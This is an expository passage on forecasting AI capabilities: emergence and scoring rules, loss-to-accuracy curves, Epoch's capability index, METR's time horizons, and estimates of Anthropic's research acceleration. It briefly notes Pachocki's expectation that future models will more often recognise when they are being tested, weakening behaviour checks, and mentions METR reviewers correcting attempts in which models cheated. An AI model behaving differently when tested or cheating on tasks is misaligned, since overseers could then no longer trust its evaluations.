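If scoring rules caused all the jumps, a score that gives partial credit should remove them. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, tested this with over 30 models, of 300 million to 32 billion parameters, that they trained on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. On eight of twelve benchmarks, scores rose steadily from the start as the loss fell. On the other four (MMLU, a similar Chinese exam, and English and Chinese versions of the GSM8K word problems), scores stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to climb.

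For the two exams, Du and colleagues also measured the probability that the models gave the right option. This score is continuous, but it too began to improve only once the loss was low enough. The question format doesn't seem to be the cause, because models improved from the start on a reading test with similar multiple-choice questions. Du and colleagues suspect that the exams and word problems are harder. Scores climbed gradually after the threshold.

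The Brier score, another measure with partial credit, gave a less clear result. It adds up the squared differences between the probabilities a model gives to the options and the correct values (1 for the right option and 0 for the rest), so lower is better. The score had begun to fall before the threshold, but a model can lower its score just by becoming less overconfident. A model that always puts all its confidence in a random one of four options averages 1.5, while a model that gives each option 25% gets 0.75 without knowing any more answers. This weakens one of Schaeffer's results, in which the jumps of a Google model family on multiple-choice tasks disappeared under the Brier score, because some of that smooth improvement could have come from better-judged confidence.

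Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found that jumps can also come from chance differences between training runs. Each run starts from random settings, and on some tasks nearly every run ends up either good or bad. Suppose that 10% of small models learn a task and 60% of larger ones do. A developer who trains one model of each size will probably see a failure followed by a success, and may conclude that the ability needs the larger size, even though the probability of success has risen gradually. Zhao and colleagues saw this split between good and bad runs even with continuous measures of loss. It could also appear at sizes well below the one where most runs succeed, so a developer who trains several small models might get an early warning from a lucky one.

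*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, concludes that the choice of score explains some but not all reported cases of emergence. It cites sharp changes in continuous scores, in the loss on single examples and in models' internal representations. For a forecaster, how sharp a change is matters less than whether smaller models show any sign of it. Du and colleagues trained 28 of their models on at most 500 billion tokens each, and all 28 stayed close to chance on the two exams and the word problems, so their scores would have given a developer almost nothing to extrapolate.

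### Going through the loss

The usual way to forecast a benchmark score has two stages. The developer first predicts the new model's loss $L$ from its compute, using a scaling law. She then predicts its accuracy from that loss, using a curve fitted to smaller models. A common choice is the logistic curve

$$\text{accuracy} = b + \frac{a}{1+e^{-k(L-L_0)}},$$

where $b$ is the score from guessing, $a+b$ is the highest score the curve can reach, $L_0$ is the loss at which accuracy is halfway between the two, and $k$ (a negative number) sets how steeply accuracy rises as the loss falls.

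Suppose a benchmark has four options per question, with $b=0.25$, $a=0.7$, $L_0=1.9$ and $k=-20$. If the developer predicts a loss of 1.90, she will predict an accuracy of 60%. If the loss turns out to be 1.95, the accuracy will be 44%, and at 1.85 it will be 76%. An error of less than 3% in the predicted loss therefore causes an error of about 16 percentage points in the predicted accuracy. The problem is worse if all her small models have losses between 2.1 and 2.2. Their accuracies will lie between about 25% and 26%, and she won't be able to tell from them where the curve starts to rise, or whether it ever does.

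In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) examined how often the second stage works. A downstream task is one that people care about for its own sake, such as answering exam questions, unlike predicting the next token. The paper used 46 downstream tasks from an earlier study by Gadre and others, which had reported that performance scales reliably. It sorted the tasks by how accuracy changed as the loss fell. On 18 of them (39%), accuracy closely followed a simple curve that a developer could extend. On the other 28, accuracy got worse, went up and down, was very noisy, showed no trend, or stayed flat and then rose sharply.

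Models also clearly improved on some of the 28 tasks outside the 39%, but too abruptly to extrapolate. A task without a trend may just be too hard for every model in the study. The 39% figure also depends on which 46 tasks Gadre's team chose.

The relation between loss and accuracy also changed with seemingly minor details. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two collections of web text, C4 and RedPajama. For a given loss on C4, the RedPajama models seemed to do better on a conversational question-answering test, but for a given loss on computer code, the C4 models seemed to do better. In another comparison, accuracy on a common-sense test went up and down in one research group's data but followed a clean curve in another's. The groups differed in details such as how many answer choices they gave the models.

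### Going straight from compute to accuracy

Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, replied that benchmark scores are predictable if the developer leaves out the loss altogether. They work at Apple and ran 130 training experiments, with models of up to 17 billion parameters and 350 billion tokens of text. For models with a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters, they fitted the formula

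$$-\ln Q = \frac{A}{C^{\alpha}},$$

where $Q$ is the accuracy, $C$ is the training compute, and $A$ and $\alpha$ are constants for each benchmark. On multiple-choice tests they first rescaled the accuracy so that guessing counts as zero.

Suppose a model trained with $10^{21}$ operations scores 20% and $\alpha$ is 0.25. The formula then gives 0.6% at $10^{19}$ operations, 6% at $10^{20}$, 40% at $10^{22}$, 60% at $10^{23}$ and 75% at $10^{24}$. The scores are near zero at first and then climb quickly, but a developer can use the formula to predict the climb. The ten-token example leads to a formula of the same form, because $-\ln Q$ is ten times the loss per token, so if that loss falls as a power of compute, $-\ln Q$ does too. However, real benchmarks mix questions of many lengths and difficulties, and Krajewski and colleagues don't claim to know why their formula works.

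They fitted it to runs of at most $6\times10^{21}$ operations and used it to predict runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The predictions were off by an average of 2.0 percentage points across twelve benchmarks, with averages of 0.5 points on a set of science questions and 5.6 on GSM8K. When they compared methods, the direct formula was off by 1.5 points on average, and two versions of the two-stage method by 4.4 and 4.7. The two-stage curves often fitted the smaller runs well but predicted the larger ones badly, which Krajewski and colleagues attribute to errors in the first stage growing in the second.

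These results are good, but they cover a modest range of training compute. The largest runs used about $4\times10^{22}$ operations, roughly 2,500 times less than the largest commercial runs of late 2025. Krajewski and colleagues also tested only pretrained models, so their results leave out the effects of post-training.

### Why both results can hold

Lourie and colleagues predicted accuracy from loss and counted every task in Gadre's list, including any that were too hard for the models. Krajewski and colleagues instead predicted accuracy from compute. They kept the training method and data mixture fixed and, when fitting the formula, left out runs that scored less than 5 points above chance.

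One of their experiments shows how much these conditions matter. When they trained models on C4 alone, the formula still fitted eight of the twelve benchmarks well, but the models scored at chance on mathematics and programming. A researcher who had only those models would have counted both among the tasks with no trend.

Using the same pretraining data also makes predictions from loss more reliable. In Du's experiments, models of different sizes with the same loss got about the same scores. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites a later finding that this holds even when the architecture and the tokenizer change, as long as the data stay the same. Lourie's reversals came from comparing models trained on different data, so they don't contradict this.

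A developer with a stable training method can therefore forecast scores fairly well on tasks that her models can already partly do. Krajewski's procedure discards results near chance, so it has no data for tasks on which every model is still guessing. The developer learns where the threshold was only after a model has crossed it. People who worry about new and dangerous abilities mostly want forecasts for tasks that no model can do yet, and neither the loss nor the direct formula provides them.

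### Using more than the average loss

One problem is that the average loss hides differences between models. A model that gives every correct token a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69. A model that gives half of them 0.9 and the other half 0.28 has the same loss, although the two may be good at quite different things. Two methods from 2026 try to use the information that averaging discards.

*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a small neural network that forecasts how a language model's scores will change during the rest of its training. The network was trained on 144 training runs, each with scores on 66 tasks. For a new run, it takes the scores from the first fifth of training and the probabilities that the language model gives to 256,000 individual tokens, and it predicts the later scores. Its average error was 1.99 points. Logistic curves had an error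 of 3.56 points, even though Hu and colleagues gave them the true future loss, which a real forecaster would have to predict.

Most of the advantage seems to come from the early scores. Hu and colleagues also built a version that used no losses or token probabilities, and it still beat the logistic curves on nine of the ten tasks for which they give separate results. The full network did better than this version on all ten, so the data on individual tokens also helps. The method can let a developer stop a disappointing run early, but it only works once the run has started, and early scores that are all at chance are of little use to it.

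Proxy metrics can detect progress on tasks that a model still fails. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) give a model someone else's worked solution and measure how well it predicts each token. A model that can't yet solve a problem may still assign high probability to the crucial steps, given the steps before them. The researchers compute 80 statistics from these predictions, such as how often the model's top choice matches the solution on rare tokens, and combine them into one score.

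They used this score to rank 18 reasoning models from six families on difficult tests of mathematics, science and programming. They used four of the tests and some of the models to choose how to combine the statistics, then ranked all the models on the other two tests. These rankings had an average correlation of 0.81 with the true ones, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no relation. Loss on general web text had a correlation of only 0.36, as one would expect when the models have different training data. In a separate experiment, the proxies predicted accuracy at up to 18 times the compute with about half the error of existing methods.

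A correct ranking doesn't show how high the scores will be. The solutions in the ranking experiment also came from three strong language models rather than human experts, so a model might do well partly because it writes in a similar style. But the method addresses the main weakness of the others, since a model's predictions can improve while its test score is still zero. It still requires knowing the task and having a solution to it.

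### The abilities that OpenAI ties to its losses

OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki expects further progress in pretraining to let models do tasks that no one has thought of testing, and nobody has solutions to such tasks. In the essay that accompanied its loss series, OpenAI paired several losses on its own code with abilities that its models had at that point.

| Loss | Ability |
|---|---|
| About 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | Fluent conversation |
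| About 0.91 (GPT-4) | Productive use of written-out reasoning |
| Below 0.8 | "Transformative" abilities in fields such as cybersecurity and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | Groundbreaking results on open mathematics problems |

Pachocki writes that it was "not at all clear a priori" that these abilities would appear at these losses. He expects more transformative abilities when the loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, but says that he doesn't know what they will be and that OpenAI may not be testing for them today.

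The pairings are approximate. OpenAI published losses for only 13 models, so an ability it first noticed at 0.76 could have appeared anywhere between that loss and the loss of the previous model its researchers tried on the same problems. GPT-4 could already use written-out reasoning, but OpenAI needed later training to turn this into modern reasoning models. The list therefore depends on what people tried with each model as well as on the loss. Du's threshold of 2.2 makes it plausible that some abilities begin at a particular loss, but Du's models all had the same training data, which is probably not true of OpenAI's.

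The burst of mathematical results at 0.76 may also be partly due to the effect Schaeffer describes. A model that gets each step right 97% of the time completes a 100-step proof in about 5% of attempts, and one that gets each step right 99% of the time completes it in about 37%. Mathematicians would therefore start to see large numbers of proofs after a small improvement in accuracy per step. If so, the proofs would be just as valuable, but OpenAI could have had some warning if it had measured how often its earlier models got single steps right.

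The forecast for 0.68 to 0.70 is hard to disprove, because it names no ability and a better model will nearly always do something new. Pachocki uses it mainly as a reason for caution. He also expects that models at that level will more often recognise when someone is testing them, and that the main current methods of checking their behaviour will work less well. He wants developers to agree on how to evaluate such models before anyone uses them.

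## Combining many benchmarks into one capability score

Pretraining loss doesn't measure what post-training adds, and a single benchmark is only useful until it saturates. A capability index is meant to avoid both problems by linking many benchmarks, old and new, and giving each model one score.

### Ability and difficulty

Suppose that one pupil gets 70% on an easy exam and another gets 60% on a hard one. The percentages don't show which pupil knows more. Item response theory, which psychologists use to design and score tests, deals with this by placing pupils and questions on the same scale. Each pupil has an ability $\theta$, each question has a difficulty $\beta$, and the chance of a right answer depends on the gap between them. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, gives a standard version for multiple-choice questions:

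$$p(\theta) = c + \frac{1-c}{1+e^{-\alpha(\theta-\beta)}}.$$

Here $c$ is the chance of guessing right, which is 0.2 with five options, and $\alpha$ sets how sharply the question separates pupils whose ability is just below its difficulty from those just above it.

If guessing is impossible and $\alpha$ is 1, a pupil whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. The chance rises to 73% for a pupil one unit better and 88% for a pupil two units better. Each extra unit of ability multiplies the odds (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by $e$, or about 2.7. The curve is nearly flat at both ends, because a little more ability barely changes the chance of success on a question far too easy or far too hard for the pupil.

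The same formula can link whole benchmarks. Suppose that model A has taken benchmarks X and Y, and model B has taken only Y.

| | Benchmark X | Benchmark Y |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 88% | 27% |
| Model B | not tested | 73% |

The zero point is arbitrary, so let the difficulty of X be 0, and let $\alpha$ be 1 for both benchmarks. Model A's score of 88% on X puts its ability at 2. Its score of 27% on Y means Y's difficulty is one unit above A's ability, at 3. Model B's score of 73% on Y puts its ability one unit above Y's difficulty, at 4. B should therefore score about 98% on X, although nobody has tested it there. If A had been tested only on X, we could not compare the two models.

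The answer depends on $\alpha$. If $\alpha$ were 2 for Y, the same scores would put Y at 2.5 and model B at 3, and B's lead over A would be half as large. Two models are too few to estimate $\alpha$, so real indices need scores from many models on the same tests.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, built the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. They predict the score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ as

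$$\text{score}(m,b) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)}},$$

where $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ the benchmark's difficulty and $\alpha_b$ its slope. They had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations, and every model had taken at least four of the benchmarks. A program starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, then adjusts them all to bring the predicted scores as close as possible to the real ones.

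The benchmark scores don't fully determine the scale. Adding 5 to every capability and every difficulty leaves the gaps between them unchanged, so the predicted scores stay the same. Halving every capability and difficulty while doubling every slope also leaves the predictions unchanged. Ho and colleagues therefore set the difficulty of one benchmark, an old common-sense test called WinoGrande, to 0 and its slope to 1.

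On this scale GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. Epoch's public index uses larger numbers, about 126 for GPT-4 and 150 for GPT-5, so one unit in the paper equals roughly 23 index points. GPT-6 Astra scored 167, the highest on the index in September 2026. In the paper, the best score had risen by 0.55 units a year, or about 13 index points, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67 units. Epoch's September 2026 update put growth since September 2024 at 14 points a year. Ho and colleagues did not give their program release dates or compute figures, so the method does not force the scores to rise steadily.

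Faults in the benchmarks affect the index. On SWE-bench Verified, for example, faulty tasks may limit even a perfect model to a score of about 84%. With a slope of 1, the formula would put that model only 1.7 units above the benchmark's difficulty, however capable it was. Scores on harder benchmarks would correct some of this error, but Ho and colleagues think their difficulty estimates for the newest ones are too high, because few models have done well on them. Many of the outside scores also come from tests run with different harnesses.

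### From points to hours

Nobody can tell from the index scale alone what a model with 180 points could do, because a point doesn't correspond to a number of tasks. One remedy is to compare a difference in scores with the gap between two familiar models. For example, a year's growth of 0.55 units is about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Another is to convert the score into a time horizon, here the length of task that a model completes half the time.

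Ho and colleagues took the models that had both a capability score and a time horizon from METR, fitted a line to about 60% of them and checked it on the rest. The result was

$$\text{horizon in minutes} = e^{\,3.69\,C_m - 4.58}.$$

This gives a horizon of 3.8 minutes for GPT-4 and 181 minutes for GPT-5. METR's own estimates in January 2026 were 3.5 and 214 minutes. As a rule of thumb, the horizon doubles with every increase of 0.19 units, or 4.3 points on Epoch's index. If the index rises 14 points a year, the horizon doubles in a little under four months.

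The capability score accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon ($R^2=0.85$). Most individual benchmarks accounted for less, with a median of 62% among the 18 that had enough data. Newer models have both higher scores and longer horizons, which makes the good fit less impressive.

The rule is riskier outside the range in which Ho and colleagues fitted it. GPT-6 Astra is 17 points above GPT-5, which would multiply the horizon by 15, to about 46 hours. METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable, so nobody can check this estimate. Ho and colleagues also extended the trend to October 2028 and got a capability of 4.4 and a horizon of 17 weeks, with an interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. For a capability of 4.4, the formula as printed gives about 1,900 hours, which is 11 weeks of round-the-clock work or almost a year of 40-hour weeks. They seem to have counted 168-hour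 weeks, so a reader who assumes working weeks will greatly underestimate the forecast horizon.

### What "twice as fast" means

A claim that progress has doubled in speed does not depend on the size of the unit. Converting units to index points multiplies both the earlier and later speeds by 23, so their ratio stays the same. But stretching the top of the scale more than the bottom changes the ratio. The stretched scale would fit the benchmark scores equally well, as long as the researchers also stretched the logistic curve to match.

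For example, suppose a company's best model starts with a horizon of one hour and gains 10 points a year for two years. By the rule of thumb, its horizon is about 5 hours after one year and 25 hours after two. The horizon grows by five times as many hours in the second year as in the first, even though the model gains the same number of points each year.

The logistic scale is one reasonable choice, because each additional point multiplies the odds of success on a given benchmark by the same factor. If a capability index rises twice as fast, the logarithm of those odds also rises twice as fast, but a model's usefulness, or the number of jobs it can do, does not necessarily grow twice as fast.

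### One ability or several

Epoch's method assumes that a single number can describe a model. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto used up to three numbers in their 2024 work on observational scaling laws, which Kearns describes. They applied principal component analysis to the scores of 77 models on 7 benchmarks. This technique finds the weighted sum of the scores that captures the most variation between models, then the weighted sum that captures the most of what is left, and so on. The first component captured about 80% of the variation, and the first three together captured 96.7%.

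They then related the components to training compute. If $c_i$ is the compute of model $i$, which belongs to family $f$, its list of capabilities $s_i$ and its score $b_i$ on a new task are

$$s_i \approx t_f\log c_i + v_f, \qquad b_i \approx \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\beta^{\top}s_i+\alpha)}}.$$

The constants $t_f$ and $v_f$ vary by model family, since one company may get more capability from the same compute than another, while $\beta$ and $\alpha$ vary by task and are the same for every family. A forecaster can therefore pool the published scores of many families without training any models. Ruan and colleagues fitted the formula to weaker models and used it to predict the performance of stronger ones, including on some tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent. The predictions were more accurate than those from compute or parameter count alone.

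Kearns has two objections. Principal component analysis has no term for error, so a benchmark's quirks, such as an odd answer format, end up in the capabilities. The largest component may also be little more than a measure of model size. Psychologists' factor models do allow for error, but the ones that researchers have applied to language models ignore size altogether. Kearns's structured capabilities model combines the two approaches:

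$$B' = L\,[\,w\log n\,] + E.$$

$B'$ holds the benchmark scores, adjusted for guessing and for the S-shaped curve. Model size $n$, the number of parameters, affects each capability through the weights $w$. The capabilities affect the scores through $L$, and $E$ contains the errors. Kearns fitted this equation to the scores of 4,395 open models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult questions on topics ranging from logic to sarcasm. The equation fitted better than an ordinary factor model after allowing for the number of constants, and it predicted scores on tasks left out of the fit more accurately than Ruan's method. It did not produce the single dominant factor found in the ordinary model.

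The better predictions are a good reason to include size, but they don't show that general ability is an illusion. Older children do better than younger ones on almost every school test. Adjusting for age removes much of the common factor in their scores, but the older children really can read and add better. Similarly, a larger model may have more general ability because it is larger. Parameter count is also a rough measure of scale, since it ignores the amount of training data. In a 2024 study of 591 open models by Ilić and Gignac, which Kearns also reviews, parameter count explained only 25% of the variation in a general factor that accounted for 66% of the variation in scores.

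Time could produce a general factor even without any general ability. Suppose that skill at mathematics and skill at describing pictures have nothing to do with each other, but companies improve both by 10 points a year. Among models released in the same year, each skill varies independently with a standard deviation of 5 points. Over four years of releases, the correlation between the two skills will be

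$$\frac{125}{125+25} \approx 0.83,$$

because the yearly improvement contributes a variance of 125 to both and the independent differences add 25 to each. One principal component would then capture about 92% of the variation in two unrelated skills. A stricter test would compare models of the same age and size, where the common trend can't hide differences between skills.

Researchers who look for separate abilities find some. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell and Hao, 2023) identified factors for reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. However, it covered only 29 models, and its factors fitted the scores poorly by the usual standards of social science. Ho and colleagues found that, compared with what their capability scores predicted, Claude models did better on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which uses images, while Google's Gemini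 models did better on GeoBench. A second component in Epoch's data, which Epoch's Greg Burnham named "Claudiness", separates models that are strong at coding but weak at vision and mathematics.

The choice of benchmarks also affects the score. If Epoch split one benchmark in half and entered both halves, that benchmark would count roughly twice, with the same questions. Most benchmarks have answers that a computer can check, and Ho and colleagues suspect that theirs lean towards mathematics and reasoning. An index built from tests of bedside manner and humour might rank the models differently.

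A single score fairly summarizes how general-purpose models have improved on existing tests. Companies have trained these models on similar data and tried to improve most skills at once, and a model trained for only one skill could break the pattern. The combined score is most reliable for comparing models from different years and much less reliable for choosing between current rivals. In Ho's data, the top ten models were within about 0.2 units of each other, or four months of progress. Scores on image tests are more useful to a buyer who needs help with images.

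### Has progress accelerated?

Researchers can use a long series of scores to check whether progress has sped up. Ho and colleagues fitted two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint. The best score rose by 0.35 units a year until April 2024 and by 0.69 a year after that, 1.95 times as fast. When they tried the procedure on simulated data with no acceleration, it falsely detected acceleration 38% of the time on average, so they recommend it only as an initial warning. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* later supported the finding. It tested which curves best predicted data they had not been fitted to, and found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures, apparently because of reasoning models.

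Anthropic has its own version of the index. METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining the company's internal data for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. In the summary that thezvi quotes, METR estimates that the scores of Anthropic's models have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Based on this and other evidence, METR judges that progress on well-specified tasks is about twice as fast as it was between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3.

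The earlier period begins almost exactly at Epoch's breakpoint, so METR describes a further acceleration beyond the one from reasoning models. An earlier system card, for Anthropic's Haiku 5.5, gave an acceleration of 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's figure is higher because it includes new, unreleased Anthropic models.

METR's result ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under reasonable alternative analyses, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). When METR included models from every developer, the figure was 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the change, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. On Epoch's own index, the best score rose by 17 points in the 13 months between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra, only slightly faster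 than the trend of 14 points a year. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, guesses that Anthropic's index contains more coding and agentic tasks, while mathematics has more influence at the top of Epoch's. If so, both indices may be accurate for the tasks they cover.

The philosopher Toby Ord objects to fitting a straight line, because Anthropic's Mythos model came from a much larger training run, which might have caused a single jump. Rodriguez, who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, reports that progress was only about 1.4 times as fast once Ord allowed for the jump. On that reading, roughly a quarter of the year's growth came from one model, and a company can't repeat such a jump every few months. The AI-safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied that METR based its conclusion mainly on other evidence, and that the scores were just the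 part Anthropic let it publish.

Outsiders can't check that reply, because Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information and removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, but said that the details would show other developers how to go faster, in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Readers can see an estimate of 1.9 with a wide interval, but they have to trust METR that the hidden evidence supports it.

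The cause of the acceleration is even less certain than its size. METR is confident that training compute did not start growing faster, and guesses that about 80% of the current acceleration comes from Anthropic's use of AI in its research. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, accepts that AI has sped up the research but thinks the figure ignores a different input, the compute that researchers use to test ideas. He uses a model in which software progress is proportional to

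$$(\text{research labour})^{0.55} \times (\text{research compute})^{0.45}.$$

If AI makes researchers more productive, Anthropic has a strong incentive to buy more compute for their experiments. Tadepalli calculates that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration once this extra compute is included.

Under the formula, progress doubles if AI doubles the effective labour and Anthropic doubles the research compute to match. The labour alone would have multiplied progress by $2^{0.55}$, or 1.46, which is 46% of the increase. The compute alone would have given 37%, and the remaining 17% requires both. These percentages don't determine how to divide that 17%, or whether AI should get credit for compute that Anthropic bought because of it. But separating labour from compute matters for prediction, because a company that runs out of money or chips will lose the part of the increase that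 depends on compute.

These disagreements matter in practice because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI speeds up research enough to produce two years of progress in one. An estimate of 1.9 with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8 can't show which side of 2 the company is on. In August, Anthropic reported that progress had sped up by less than a factor of 2, while METR calculated 1.97 from the company's private numbers, according to Rodriguez. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic has since said in a filing for its stock-market listing that it has crossed the threshold.

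METR's figure also covers only what the index measures. Infobae reports that METR warns the index may exaggerate real improvement because its tasks are easy to verify. The index could also understate improvement. Rodriguez notes that METR observed that AI's mathematics scores have not started rising much faster, even though AI systems have begun to solve problems that had defeated mathematicians for decades.

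## Measuring capability by the length of human tasks

METR's time horizon measures a model's capability in human working time instead of index points. A model with a 50% horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time on tasks in METR's collection that take a skilled person two hours. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, when a model completes a task, it is typically several times faster than the person. The horizon therefore doesn't measure how long an AI system can work alone, though people often read it that way.

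### From timed tasks to a curve

Kwa and colleagues (2025) at METR introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. A larger version, Time Horizon 1.1, followed in January 2026 with 228 tasks. Of these, 66 are single steps in a programmer's work that take between 1 and 30 seconds. Another 157 come from the HCAST collection and cover programming, machine learning and computer security. The last five are research problems from RE-Bench. Most experts can make some progress on these in eight hours, according to Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*.

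One of the longest tasks in the original collection is to write a program that matches payments across time zones and currencies. The instructions are 3,000 words long, and experts took an average of 23 hours and 37 minutes, according to Marcus in *The latest AI scaling graph*.

METR pays professionals to attempt the tasks as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the models. It discards failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the remaining times. If three people succeed in one, two and four hours, the task counts as two hours long, while the ordinary average would be 2 hours 20 minutes. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that each task typically has about four attempts. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable timing and relied on an expert's estimate.

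Each model then attempts every task several times, usually six or eight, in a harness that METR has adjusted on a separate set of tasks. A program marks each attempt as a success or a failure. Reviewers look for attempts in which the model cheated and change the marks where necessary.

Finally, METR fits a curve to each model's results. If a task takes people a time $t$, the model's probability of success is

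$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}},$$

where $h$ is the 50% horizon and $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. This is the logistic curve behind Epoch's index, with the logarithm of human time in place of a benchmark's difficulty. Solving for $t$ gives the length of task that the model completes with any chosen probability $p$:

$$t_p = h\left(\frac{1}{p}-1\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

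METR first put Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 289 minutes for a 50% success rate and 27 minutes for 80%. Those two figures determine the slope, because $27 = 289 \times (1/4)^{1/\beta}$, which makes $1/\beta$ about 1.71 and $\beta$ about 0.58. With that slope, each doubling of the task's length divides the odds of success by 1.5. The same curve also gives horizons for higher success rates:

$$\begin{aligned} t_{0.95} &= 289 \times (1/19)^{1.71} \approx 1.9 \text{ minutes}\\ t_{0.99} &= 289 \times (1/99)^{1.71} \approx 0.11 \text{ minutes} \approx 7 \text{ seconds} \end{aligned}$$

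The seven-second figure is unreliable because the curve has only two parameters and can't fit high and middling success rates separately. Its values at 95% and 99% therefore depend heavily on how the model did on much longer tasks. One of the paper's main authors estimates in a later note for METR that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks at each length, with faults in far fewer than 1% of them. If 2% of the tasks were broken, no model could reach 99% at any length, so every model's 99% horizon would be zero.

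A 50% horizon also doesn't identify which tasks the model fails. GPT-5's horizon was originally estimated at a little over two hours. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across models. In 83% of cases, a model's attempts at a task either all succeeded or all failed, whereas a fit that treated the attempts as independent predicted about 60%. If GPT-5 fails a two-hour task, the user therefore can't count on it to succeed on another try.

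### Whether the risk of failure stays constant

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simpler curve. Suppose that a model has the same chance of a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, counted in human working time. Its success rate then falls by half with every additional $h$ minutes, as a radioactive substance decays:

$$p(t) = 2^{-t/h}.$$

Kwa and colleagues reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the original study, had a time horizon of 59 minutes at a 50% success rate and 15 minutes at 80%. Ord's curve gives a similar 19 minutes at 80%, but its estimate for Opus 4.5 is much less accurate.

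| Success rate | METR's curve for Opus 4.5 | Constant failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 289 minutes | 289 minutes |
| 80% | 27 minutes | 93 minutes |
| 95% | 2 minutes | 21 minutes |
| 99% | 7 seconds | 4 minutes |

In 2026 Ord changed his mind and concluded that the failure rate declines as a task goes on. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) replies that the curve can't show this, because it combines tasks of different difficulty.

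Suppose a collection contains two kinds of task in equal numbers, and the model has a constant failure rate on each. Its half-life is 10 hours on the easy kind and 30 minutes on the hard kind. Averaged over both, its success rate is 59% on one-hour tasks, 47% on two-hour tasks, 38% on four-hour tasks and 29% on eight-hour tasks. The success rate falls by a fifth of its value between one and two hours, but by only about 7% of its value with each extra hour between four and eight. The failure rate seems to fall, but only because almost all the successes on long tasks are on the easy kind. Zhao proves that such a mixture could produce any METR curve with a $\beta$ of 1 or less, and Opus 4.5's is 0.58.

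Zhao's own test uses repeated attempts. If the failure rate on a task is constant, two successful attempts at a one-hour task are as likely as one successful attempt at a two-hour task of the same kind, because both require two hours without a fatal mistake. If the rate fell during a task, the two-hour attempt would be more likely to succeed. In METR's original data, the five leading models succeeded on both attempts more often than either a constant or a falling rate would allow, given Zhao's assumptions. In the data from Time Horizon 1.1, the result depends on how METR obtained the human times.

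A rising failure rate would explain this, but so would a weak link between how hard tasks are for a model and how long they take people. Zhao thinks that only experiments with the same task at several lengths can tell these explanations apart. The answer matters for deciding when to check a model's work, because a model with a falling failure rate needs less supervision once it has got through the first hour.

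The 80% horizon is sensitive to the same differences between tasks. Zhao cites work by Moss in which accounting for these differences changed the 80% horizon by about a factor of ten. In another analysis Zhao cites, requiring a model to succeed in all four of its attempts made the 50% horizon about 2.3 times shorter.

### A doubling every seven months, or every three

To measure progress, METR plots the models' horizons against their release dates $d$ and fits a straight line to the logarithm,

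$$\log_2 h = a + \frac{d}{D},$$

where $D$ is the doubling time. The release dates play no part in estimating the horizons, so nothing in the method forces the points to lie on a line. For leading models from 2019 to 2025, Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of about seven months. An exponential curve fitted much better than a linear one, or than a hyperbola, which would reach infinity at a finite date.

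For Time Horizon 1.1, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53. The number of tasks that take humans eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR also moved the tests to different software and re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models. Some of the results follow, in minutes, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Model | Original tasks | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) |
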